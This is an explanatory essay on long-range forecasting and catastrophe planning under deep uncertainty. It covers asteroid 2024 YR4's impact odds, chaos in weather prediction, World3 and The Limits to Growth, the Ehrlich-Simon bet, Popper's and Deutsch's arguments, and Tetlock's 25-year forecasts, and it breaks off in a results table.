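# Predicting the distant future and preparing for long-term catastrophes under deep uncertainty

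## What can be foreseen, and what deep uncertainty means

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to predict what will happen decades or centuries from now. People forecast population, energy use, sea level, war and human survival, using methods that range from orbital mechanics to asking a panel of experts for numerical estimates. Planning for long-term catastrophes has a different aim, which is to make a distant disaster less likely or less harmful. Governments, engineers and researchers usually do this without knowing when or whether the disaster will happen.

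The subject raises three questions. Can anyone predict the distant future? If not, can people still make its catastrophes less likely? And does the effort take money and attention from people who need help now? Even if the answer to the first is no, the other two remain open. Homeowners, for example, buy smoke alarms without knowing whether their houses will burn down.

How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on whether it is based on physical law, on the rate at which a kind of event recurs, or on a trend that will hold only if people keep inventing and choosing in a certain way. Most forecasts that matter combine these. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe economic growth, life spans and trading patterns as blends of deterministic and random processes, less predictable than the orbits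 of planets but more predictable than the behaviour of single particles.

### Physical law: the case of asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to wreck a city. Its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 was about 1% when the space agencies first announced it, according to CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate then rose to 2.3% and, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Another night of observations lowered it to 1.5%, the next night's lowered it to 0.28%, and by the end of the month it had fallen to 0.004%.

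Such changes in the estimate are expected as observations improve. An early orbit is a spread of possible orbits, so the places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact can be pictured as a long line, with Earth covering a short stretch of it. If every place on the line is equally likely and the line is 100 Earths long, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line. Once it is 33 Earths long, with Earth still on it, the chance is 3%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. When the line shortens enough that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and collapse as the well-understood pattern for such objects.

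Ruling out an impact on the Moon took longer. When asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, it had a 4% chance of striking the Moon, and most people assumed that nobody would see it again until 2028, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) recounts. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, close to its predicted position, as they report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*. Eight new position measurements reduced the error in one key coordinate of the 2032 flyby from 23,000 km to 720 km. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. In September, Farnocchia (2026) restated in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that it will not hit Earth in 2032 or at any other time in the next hundred years.

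That century-long forecast is trustworthy because nearly all the force on an asteroid comes from gravity, and astronomers know how gravity behaves. The largest force they left out is the faint recoil as an asteroid gives off heat absorbed from the sun, which de Wit and colleagues calculated would widen the 2032 error by only 5%.

### How small errors grow

The atmosphere also obeys physical law, but nobody can forecast the weather a century ahead. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, found out why using three equations for a fluid warmed from below. The equations contain no randomness, so the same start always leads to the same future. But *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) shows that their solutions never settle into a repeating cycle, and that two starting points that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart. Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the weather sufficiently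 far ahead without exact knowledge of the present, but he didn't know whether that meant "a few days or a few centuries".

Better instruments extend a forecast only a little because errors grow by doubling. Suppose that the errors double every two days and that the forecast is useless once they reach a certain size. If today's weather were measured ten times more accurately, the error would start at a tenth of its former size and take about 3.3 doublings to grow back (because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10). The forecast would therefore stay useful for about 6.6 more days. A thousandfold improvement would add about 20 days.

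Two days is a round number for illustration. Lorenz (1982), *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, listed earlier estimates of five and three days, and got roughly 2.4 days from the model that European forecasters were then using. With 2.4 days, the tenfold gain adds about eight days to the forecast.

Even this may be too optimistic, since it implies that a forecaster could predict any distance ahead with enough effort. In 1969 Lorenz proposed a fixed limit, which Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Weather models divide the air into boxes. Smaller boxes capture smaller swirls, but errors in small swirls grow faster, so each halving of the box size extends the forecast by half as much as the last. If a model starts with seven good days, the first halving adds 3.5 days and the second adds 1.75, and the total never exceeds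 14 days however small the boxes become.

The two-week limit is now in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of a machine-learning weather model until its forecasts fitted what had happened, and the forecasts then kept some skill for more than 30 days. They needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, and whether anyone can find them in real time is an open question. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models forecast well but lack the explosive growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, and traced this to training data with the small, fast motions smoothed away. Such models may therefore be a poor guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

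Whoever is right, the disagreement is about a matter of weeks. Chaos does not rule out predicting averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 3 July 2060, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### Rates, and how risk adds up

Similarly, an insurer can't know which houses will burn next year, but only needs to estimate what share will. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of houses on a hillside. Engineers can't say when one will slide, but they can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the severity of storms.

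Over long periods a small rate turns into a large cumulative risk, the probability that an event happens at least once. If the chance in any one year is f, the chance of getting through that year unharmed is 1 - f. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 - f)^T. So the cumulative risk is

1 - (1 - f)^T.

A hazard with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 63.4% chance of occurring at least once in a century (1 - 0.99^100). A hazard can therefore be more likely than not to occur within a lifetime or so, even though no one can know when. People tend to miscalculate the risk over a century, some by adding up the yearly chances to get 100% and others by assuming it is still 1%. Tetlock and colleagues cite a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates.

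The formula holds only if the yearly chance stays the same and each year is independent of the others. It also needs a value for f. Long records help us estimate f for floods, but there are none for nuclear war between great powers, so f is a matter of judgement, and uncertainty about it changes the answer. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the century's risk is 9.5% in one case and 85.3% in the other. These average to about 47%, well below the 63.4% for a known yearly chance of 1%.

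### Trends that people can change

Forecasts of technology, wealth or population usually extend a trend that results from human decisions, and people can decide differently in the future. Before the Channel Tunnel between England and France opened in 1994, most studies greatly overestimated how many passengers it would carry. They did not account for cheap airlines or for the ferry companies' freedom to change their prices.

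People can also react to the forecast itself. A famine warning may lead farmers to plant more, which prevents the famine. Careful forecasters therefore often offer conditional projections, which state what would follow if certain assumptions held but leave open whether they will. Readers tend to forget that the projections depend on those assumptions.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" and "uncertainty" mean nearly the same thing. The economist Frank Knight distinguished them in 1921, using "risk" for chances that people can calculate and "uncertainty" for those they can't. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

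Deep uncertainty means that the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Damage from climate change in 2100 is an example. Scientists have good models of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but emissions depend on politics and on technology that does not exist yet. Experts disagree about whether to assign probabilities to emission paths at all. Even people who agreed on all the numbers could disagree about how much a loss in 2100 should count against a cost today. Planners in this position sometimes look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, rather than the best plan.

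Distance in time doesn't by itself make uncertainty deep. The path of the asteroid 2024 YR4 over the next century involves ordinary risk, while the effect of a new technology five years from now may be deeply uncertain.

An obvious reply to Knight and Keynes is that anyone can put a number on anything. A historian asked for the chance of a nuclear war before 2100 can say 10%. But that number may be of little use, and we can find out only by collecting many such estimates and checking them against what happened.

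### Checking a probability

A single outcome can rarely show whether a probability forecast was right. The asteroid 2024 YR4 will miss Earth, but that doesn't make the forecast of a 3.1% chance of impact wrong. The forecast would look wrong if twenty out of a hundred objects, each given a 3% chance, hit. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose that one of ten countries has a coup. Anna had given every country a 10% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the country in danger from the rest. Ben had given 60% to the country that has the coup and 5% to each of the others. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.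 Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.81 on the country with the coup and 0.01 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.09. Ben scores 0.16 on the country with the coup and 0.0025 on each of the others, an average of about 0.018.

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare catastrophes. If one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. These scores are almost identical, even though the estimates differ tenfold. Telling the experts apart would take hundreds of comparable cases, and nobody would be left to score a forecast after human extinction.

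### Predicting an event and predicting a difference

People still have to act on such numbers, and they usually do so by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Palmer describes how relief agencies have come to work this way. They used to wait for a storm or flood to strike before sending food and medicine. Now they set a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability passes it.

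In an invented example, sending supplies before a possible storm costs an agency $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm if the storm comes. At a 10% chance of a storm, the expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 million, which equals the cost, so the agency should send supplies whenever the chance is higher than 10%. This policy is right even if no storm comes most of the time. The same multiplication can make a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweigh everything else. Strong longtermism, the view that the best choice today is mainly decided by its effects on the very distant future, relies heavily on this calculation.

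The $10 million in that sum is the difference the supplies make, not the size of the disaster, since the storm might do $500 million of damage whatever the agency does. Predicting that difference is separate from predicting whether the storm will come. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can do nothing about it. Nobody can give the date of the next great earthquake in Tokyo, but engineers have a good idea of which buildings will stay up. Mitigation, the planners' term for reducing harm in advance, depends on knowledge like the engineers'.

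It can also remain sound when the estimate of the danger is wrong. For the hazard with a 1% yearly chance, a measure that halves that chance cuts the risk over a century from 63.4% to 39.4%, a reduction of 24 percentage points. If the true yearly chance was only 0.5%, half the estimate, the same measure cuts the risk from 39.4% to 22.1%, which is still a reduction of 17 points.

The result depends much more on how long the programme lasts. If it halves the yearly risk for ten years and then lapses, the risk over the century falls only from 63.4% to 61.5%.

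## The Limits to Growth and Popper's argument that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

The best-known long-range projection of population and industry began in 1970, when the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and businessmen, asked a team at MIT to study the next hundred years. The team built a computer model of the world called World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) concluded that growth would reach its limits within a century if it continued unchanged, and that the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industry.

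Fifteen years before *The Limits to Growth* came out, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. We can now compare the book's model, World3, with five decades of data, and the comparison is also relevant to Popper's argument.

### How World3 works

World3 tracks five quantities: population, industrial capital (the factories and machines that determine industrial output), food, non-renewable resources, and long-lived pollution such as lead and DDT. About a hundred cause-and-effect links connect them. The computer starts from the values for 1900 and calculates each step from the one before until it reaches 2100. The model contains no countries, wars or epidemics, and treats all metals and fuels as a single resource.

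Two self-reinforcing loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, who later have children of their own, and more factories produce more goods, including machines for further factories. Other loops slow this growth. Machines wear out, pollution shortens lives, and food shortages raise the death rate. Rising incomes also reduce the number of children couples want, but only after a generation or two.

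In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, people go on behaving as they had since 1900. About 95% of the original resources are still in the ground in 1970, but industry then grows so large that it uses up much of what remains within decades. Miners have to turn to poorer ores, which take more machinery to extract.

In a made-up example, industry builds 100 machines a year while 60 old ones wear out. If mining takes 10 of the new machines, 30 are left for expansion. When mining takes 40, expansion stops, and when it takes 50, industry shrinks. Farms and hospitals depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment, so they decline too. Population keeps rising until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

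The modelled world overshoots its limits because the effects of growth appear late. In a separate study, the team calculated that if farmers began to phase out DDT in 1970, the amount in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Population can likewise keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having only two children. Meadows and colleagues compared growth with such delays to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at very low speed.

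### Why more resources barely help

The team also tried doubling the resources, and the modelled world collapsed anyway. Their arithmetic for single metals helps to explain why. In 1970 the known reserves of iron ore would have lasted 240 years at that year's rate of use, but use was growing by 1.8% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, total use over T years would equal

(e^(0.018T) - 1)/0.018

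times the use in 1970. The ore runs out when this total reaches 240, which happens after

T = ln(1 + 0.018 × 240)/0.018 ≈ 93 years.

Five times as much ore would last 1,200 years at constant use, but only 173 years if use kept growing.

The formula is correct, but both of its inputs can change. Known reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow as geologists explore and as better methods make poorer ores worth mining. By the same formula, copper had 21 years left in 1970, when known reserves were 308 million tons. Miners have since extracted more than twice that much, and the US Geological Survey still puts reserves at nearly a billion tons.

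The growth rate matters even more. If the use of iron ore fell by 0.42% a year, the 240-year stock would never run out, because each year's use would shrink fast enough to keep the total below the limit. The growth rate that would exhaust the stock in 93 years is only a little more than two percentage points higher. That difference depends on recycling, substitutes and what people want to buy.

Meadows and colleagues did test better technology, adding improvements to the model one after another, most of them starting in 1975. Each time, something else ended growth before 2100.

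| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (the standard run) | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, so that each unit of output needs a quarter as much new material | Pollution |
| Also three quarters less pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
| Also twice the crop yield per hectare | Pollution |
| Also perfect birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

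The improvements in the table happen once, while growth continues. If industry cuts its pollution per unit of output by three quarters and then becomes four times as large, it pollutes as much as before. Growing fourfold takes about 28 years at 5% a year. This is why pollution returned in the run with doubled crop yields.

### The early criticisms

A group at the University of Sussex saw these one-off improvements as a central flaw. In *Models of Doom*, Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt (1973) reported that the collapse was postponed indefinitely if technology instead improved a little every year in every sector. Modellers have to choose between these assumptions before they run the model, and nobody in 1972 knew which was nearer the truth.

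The MIT team later modeled a scenario in which technology keeps improving. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) describes this scenario, which assumes that technology advances by 4% a year, well above historical rates. The rising cost of the technology still causes a decline, but a moderate one instead of a collapse.

Economists objected that the model left out prices. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that scarcity would raise a resource's price, leading people to use less of it and look for substitutes. Meadows and colleagues had included this process in a separate model of chromium, a metal with about 400 years of reserves at constant use. In that model, chromium lasted 95 years if use grew and did not respond to prices. It lasted 125 years with rising prices, better mining and substitution, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more. So they expected prices to relieve scarcity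 much less than Solow did.

Solow's argument is stronger for metals than for pollution. A manufacturer pays for copper, so it has a reason to use less, but in most places it can release carbon dioxide for little or nothing. Solow expected taxes and regulation to correct this. Herrington replies that they have not done so fully, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including indirect ones, amount to 6.4% of world economic output.

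The economist William Nordhaus attacked the method in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data" (1973). He was writing about Jay Forrester's earlier, simpler model, on which the team had based World3, and complained that Forrester had drawn none of its relationships from data. The World3 team used data where they could find any, but guessed some of the links. For instance, they assumed that ten times as much pollution would hardly shorten lives and that a hundred times as much would shorten them greatly. They tried several curves for this link and kept one because the choice made little difference to the overall pattern.

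Their general reply was that the runs were conditional projections. They wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and that the dates had no exact meaning. They also wrote that each run was valid only until growth ended, because people in a collapsing society would behave differently.

This reply applies better to the graphs than to the conclusions. *The Limits to Growth* also predicted that growth would "certainly stop within the next century" unless the present system changed in a major way, and it called a sudden decline the most probable result. These forecasts are conditional, but the condition is vague. If the world economy is still growing in 2072, a defender of the book can reply that there must have been a major change.

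*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) traces the problem to the design of the scenarios, in which continued growth always leads to collapse, whether the society is capitalist or socialist. This is hardly a bias when applied to growth in material use, because no finite stock can supply ever-increasing use. But economic growth differs from material growth. A country can get richer by writing software or making lighter cars, and the two sides disagree about how far that can go.

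### Why the data fitted several futures

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that resources would run out by 1990, though many people remember it as having done so. Herrington found the claim in a 1972 review, and points out that the turning points in all the scenario graphs come after 2000. Readers may have got the idea from the book's table of metals, which lists gold as having nine years left.

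*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) checked three of the scenarios against data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, and still did when Turner added later data in 2012 and 2014.

Herrington then used a 2004 version of the model and added the scenario with doubled resources. She compared ten variables and counted how often each scenario was the closest match, or tied for closest. The scenario with rapid technological progress scored seven, doubled resources scored six, the standard run scored four, and a "stabilized world", in which people deliberately limit growth, scored three. Of the top two, doubled resources leads to collapse, while rapid technological progress leads to a gentler decline.

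These counts also overstate how closely the scenarios matched the data. Herrington counted a scenario's value as a match if it was within 20% of the real one, and most variables met that test in all four scenarios. But her figures for the rate of change imply that food per person was already falling in every scenario while the real food supply per person was still rising. This difference in direction matters more than closeness in level because the theory is about when growth turns into decline.

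In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to vary 35 of the model's parameters until its output fitted the past fifty years as closely as possible, which reduced the total error by 18%. In the adjusted model, a shortage of resources still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. The researchers warn against relying on this timing, and the world economy kept growing in 2024 and 2025.

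Some of the fitted parameters are hard to believe. The labour force becomes 102% of the working-age population, and pollution takes 116 years to have its effect instead of 20. These values suggest that the algorithm was compensating for faults elsewhere in the model. Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fits slightly better than the one with doubled resources, the reverse of Herrington's result.

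Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (2026) adds figures for motor vehicle production to the recalibrated curve and concludes that industry is at its peak. Vehicle production is a weak guide to industry as a whole, because the pandemic and a shortage of computer chips depressed it after 2019.

Scenarios with very different futures can fit the same decades of data because a limited resource has little effect on growth until much of it has been used up. Suppose that growth slows in proportion to the share of the resource that is gone. When 5% is gone, growth runs at 95% of full speed. If the original stock was twice as large, only 2.5% is gone and growth runs at 97.5%. World statistics are far too rough to reveal this difference. The scenarios also share the same history, because the policies that distinguish them begin only in 1975, or in 2002 in the later version. Herrington found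 that the scenarios diverge strongly only after 2020.

The good fit up to 2020 is therefore evidence for the growth phase, which simple extrapolation would also have matched, but very weak evidence for a collapse. Better statistics on metals and pollution would help, but Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note that these two parts of the model are hard to test with available data. These parts also bring about the collapse in the standard run and in the run with doubled resources.

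The standard run has predicted dates poorly. According to EncycloReader, it projected that food and industrial output per person would peak in 2015 and that population would peak at 7 billion in 2030. World population passed 8 billion in 2022. The broader claim that growth will end before 2100 is still unresolved.

### A bet on five metals

The dispute about scarcity between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon did have a deadline. Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Simon, an economist, believed that raw materials become cheaper in the long run because people respond to scarcity by finding more of a material or a substitute for it. In 1980 he offered to bet on this and let his opponent choose the materials.

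Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

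Simon had been lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and the international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) worked out in *Luck or Skill?* who would have won the same bet in other ten-year periods since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten. Ehrlich would have won easily in the decade after 2000, when China's building boom drove up metal prices.

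So the bet is weak evidence about the next hundred years. Price changes over ten years depend mostly on recessions, wars and cartels, and both men were arguing about slower changes. Simon's argument was unusual in that he expected substitutes to appear but could not say what they would be, and did not think he needed to.

### Popper's five steps

Popper had based an argument on this kind of ignorance in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that social science should forecast history by finding the laws or trends that govern it. His main example was Marxism, whose followers thought they knew where history was going and had a duty to help it along. Masrani quotes the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. It can be paraphrased as follows.

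1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, that would serve as a basis for forecasting it.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

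The history of copper since 1970 supports the first step. Popper considered the second step decisive and convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will find out only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated it with a story set in the Stone Age. A forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody can invent it later.

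Popper also claimed to have a formal proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods. He published the details much later, in *The Open Universe* (1982), and credited the mathematician Alan Turing with the technique.

Popper's proof is roughly that a machine cannot forecast today what it will first conclude a year from now, because it has to go through the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. If it finishes that reasoning today, it already has the result, so the result is not a future discovery. If the reasoning takes the whole year, the forecast comes too late. Popper applied the same argument to a society of scientists, which he treated as one large predictor.

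Popper's proof concerns predictors that try to predict their own future knowledge. An outsider who already knows more could still predict what they will learn. A modern chemist sent back to 1750, for example, could have told chemists a good deal about what they were going to discover. But humanity as a whole has no such outsider to ask, so in practice it still cannot foresee its own new knowledge.

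Popper's argument rules out predicting historical developments only "to the extent" that new knowledge may affect them, a limit that people who quote him sometimes leave out. It still allows some social predictions, so economists can test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. The argument applies to the price of copper in 2080, but it hardly applies to an asteroid's path over the next century unless somebody builds a device to deflect it.

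By this standard, the separate runs of World3 are acceptable, because each shows what would follow if technology and behaviour developed in a given way. Meadows and colleagues went further when they called a collapse the most probable result, which required a view about which improvements people would make over the next hundred years. Their optimistic critics needed such a view too, since continuous progress of 1% or 2% a year in every sector is a forecast about knowledge that does not exist yet.

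### Deutsch on prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch draws on Popper to distinguish prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation of how things work, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet, such as the effects of future discoveries. He thinks that expressing a prophecy as a probability does not make it respectable.

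Deutsch thinks prophecy leans towards pessimism because people can see the problems ahead of them, but not the solutions they have yet to invent. He recalls an acquaintance in the 1970s who argued that colour television had no long-term future, because the screens needed europium, which was scarce, to produce red. The acquaintance could not know that engineers would develop screens that work without the old tubes and their phosphors.

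Deutsch concludes that a society can still prepare for the distant future. Because the worst dangers may be ones that nobody has thought of, it needs the ability to deal with unexpected problems. That requires scientific knowledge, enough wealth to apply it, and institutions that find and correct mistakes, such as open criticism and elections that remove bad governments.

There is good evidence that wealth and knowledge protect people even when nobody can predict when a disaster will strike. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti in 2010. An earthquake of about the same magnitude struck Kumamoto, Japan, in 2016 and, together with a strong shock two days earlier, directly killed about 50 people. Japan's engineers had learned from earlier earthquakes how buildings fail, and the country could afford to build better ones.

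The main difficulty for Deutsch's case is that Japan had many earthquakes to learn from. A society can correct an error only if it notices the error in time and survives it. The Limits to Growth gives a mild example in its study of DDT, whose harm keeps growing for years after people start to deal with it. Knowledge also creates new dangers, as nuclear physics did. Deutsch replies that standing still is no safer, since diseases and asteroids will come anyway, and that open societies learn faster than their enemies. That may be right on average, but a single mistake could still destroy a society before it can learn from it.

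*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* opens with Popper's objection to sacrificing one generation for later ones, and applies a similar preference for correctable errors to charity. It argues that projects with clear feedback are more likely to do good than speculative ones whose results nobody can check. Preparing for a catastrophe that can happen only once raises the same difficulty, because most of the feedback has to come from near misses, drills and smaller disasters.

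### Laws, trends and differences of degree

Masrani uses Popper's argument to criticise strong longtermism, which focuses on the very distant future. He distinguishes physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, from trends, which can stop at any time. Astronomers can use laws to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But a child who grows one foot in the first year and two feet by the second will not be fifty feet tall at fifty, because growth is only a trend. In Masrani's view, climate forecasts rest on laws, such as the greenhouse effect, while longtermists' forecasts about technology and human history rest only on trends.

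He was answering Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that forecasts about climate and about future technology (his example was dangerous AI) differ "in degree but not in kind". How much harm climate change does by 2100 depends on batteries, carbon capture and how countries get along, all of which depend on knowledge people don't have yet. Daniel reasoned that if Popper's argument rules out planning for future technology, it also rules out climate policy, and nobody wants to conclude that governments should do nothing about the climate.

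Daniel's argument is stronger here. The greenhouse effect is a law, but it yields only a projection conditional on emissions, which follow trends. Masrani himself is confident only in the most basic findings of climate science and doubts the detailed forecasts. His distinction therefore applies to the parts of a forecast, and most forecasts have parts of both kinds. Popper's phrase "to the extent" also describes a difference of degree.

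But a difference of degree can be very large. Someone forecasting warming can start from physics that scientists have tested for more than 150 years, while someone forecasting the effects of a technology that nobody has built may have no tested theory to start from. Daniel concedes that the second kind of forecast is harder. He doesn't show that it is good enough to act on, and each forecast has to be judged separately on that question.

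Daniel and Masrani also disagree about *The Limits to Growth*. Daniel cites the book, along with *The Population Bomb*, to show that planners do badly when they consider only the parts of the future that seem well defined. Masrani cites both books as examples of people mistaking trends for laws. This is not quite fair to the World3 team, who argued that the trends in population and industry would stop. They held fixed the relationships behind the trends, assuming, for instance, that as poor countries grew richer, their use of materials would follow much the same curve as that of the United States. Changing those relationships takes new knowledge or new habits, so Popper's objection still applies, but to the relationships rather than the trends.

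### Does the argument rule out probabilities?

Even if nobody can know the content of future discoveries, it may be possible to estimate the odds of what they will achieve. Pharmaceutical companies do this routinely. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and a company can plan around that figure without knowing which of its drugs will work. Similarly, the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with each doubling of the total number made. Nobody could have described the improvements in advance, but people who extended the trend forecast prices more accurately than people who ignored it.

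MacIntyre's forecaster could have avoided the problem in the same way, by predicting that "someone will find an easier way to move heavy loads." This is a prediction about future knowledge, but it does not describe the invention.

Forecasts like these need a question that people can already put into words, and usually a record of similar cases, but both can be missing. In 1900 nobody whose job was to plan for war had thought of a single bomb destroying a city, so no general had given it even a low probability. A careful forecaster can set aside some probability for dangers that are not on the list, but has no good method for deciding how much. Popper and Deutsch's argument is strongest on this point.

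The iron ore shows that forecasters can still say something useful even if we grant them this. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 thinks it equally likely that use will grow by 1.8% a year, stay constant, or fall by 0.5% a year. The known ore then lasts 93 years, 240 years or for ever. No single date would be a sensible forecast, and the average time until the ore runs out is infinite. But the forecaster can still give a one-in-three chance of running out within a century, which a steel company could use. The three growth rates and their equal odds are guesses about what people will learn and want, so how far to trust them depends on the forecaster's record with such guesses.

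## Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored 25 years later

People who forecast decades ahead rarely have a track record that anyone can check. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, searched for such records to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He found plenty of old forecasts but could learn little from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. A forecaster in 1964 expected reliable weather forecasts to come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Other forecasts were precise, but the data for checking them were poor. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the sources Muehlhauser's contractors found gave figures for other years.

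Forecasts can be hard to score even when the data are good. In 1972 someone predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Forecasters of the time seldom said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether to count a miss like this as a success. Muehlhauser also wanted to compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend, because anyone can build a good record out of easy predictions, but this was rarely possible with the old studies. Hardly any of their organisers had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

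### What Tetlock had already found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting numerical probabilities. Between 1984 and 2003 he gathered 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, his summary of the project. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

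"Chance" here means giving each possible answer the same probability. A typical question had three answers, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a seldom-mentioned result. He also relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and left out absurd answers, so the experts got no credit for knowing, say, that an economy will not grow by a million per cent.

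Muehlhauser looked up the scores from this work and found that accuracy declined less over longer forecasts than he had expected. People often cite the work as evidence that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, and Tetlock encouraged them by writing in 2015 that his experts' accuracy had declined "toward chance five years out". Most of the forecasts Tetlock called long-term covered only three to five years, so they could not show how accurate forecasts are at 25 years. But he had also asked small groups a few 25-year questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them all.

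### Questions with a fighting chance

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly. They wanted changes that happen in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years, and settled on new nuclear powers and changes to national borders. Asking who would be the American president in 2022 would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones, because nobody in 1997 could have known. Asking whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb would not have helped either, because almost everyone would have answered correctly.

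Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in secession, civil war or border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists. They all estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes and secessions. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

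Both nuclear lists had 21 questions. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was only on the first, so the event occurred for five of the 42 questions, or 12%. On the list about borders, changes occurred in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%, including South Sudan's secession and the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

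The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
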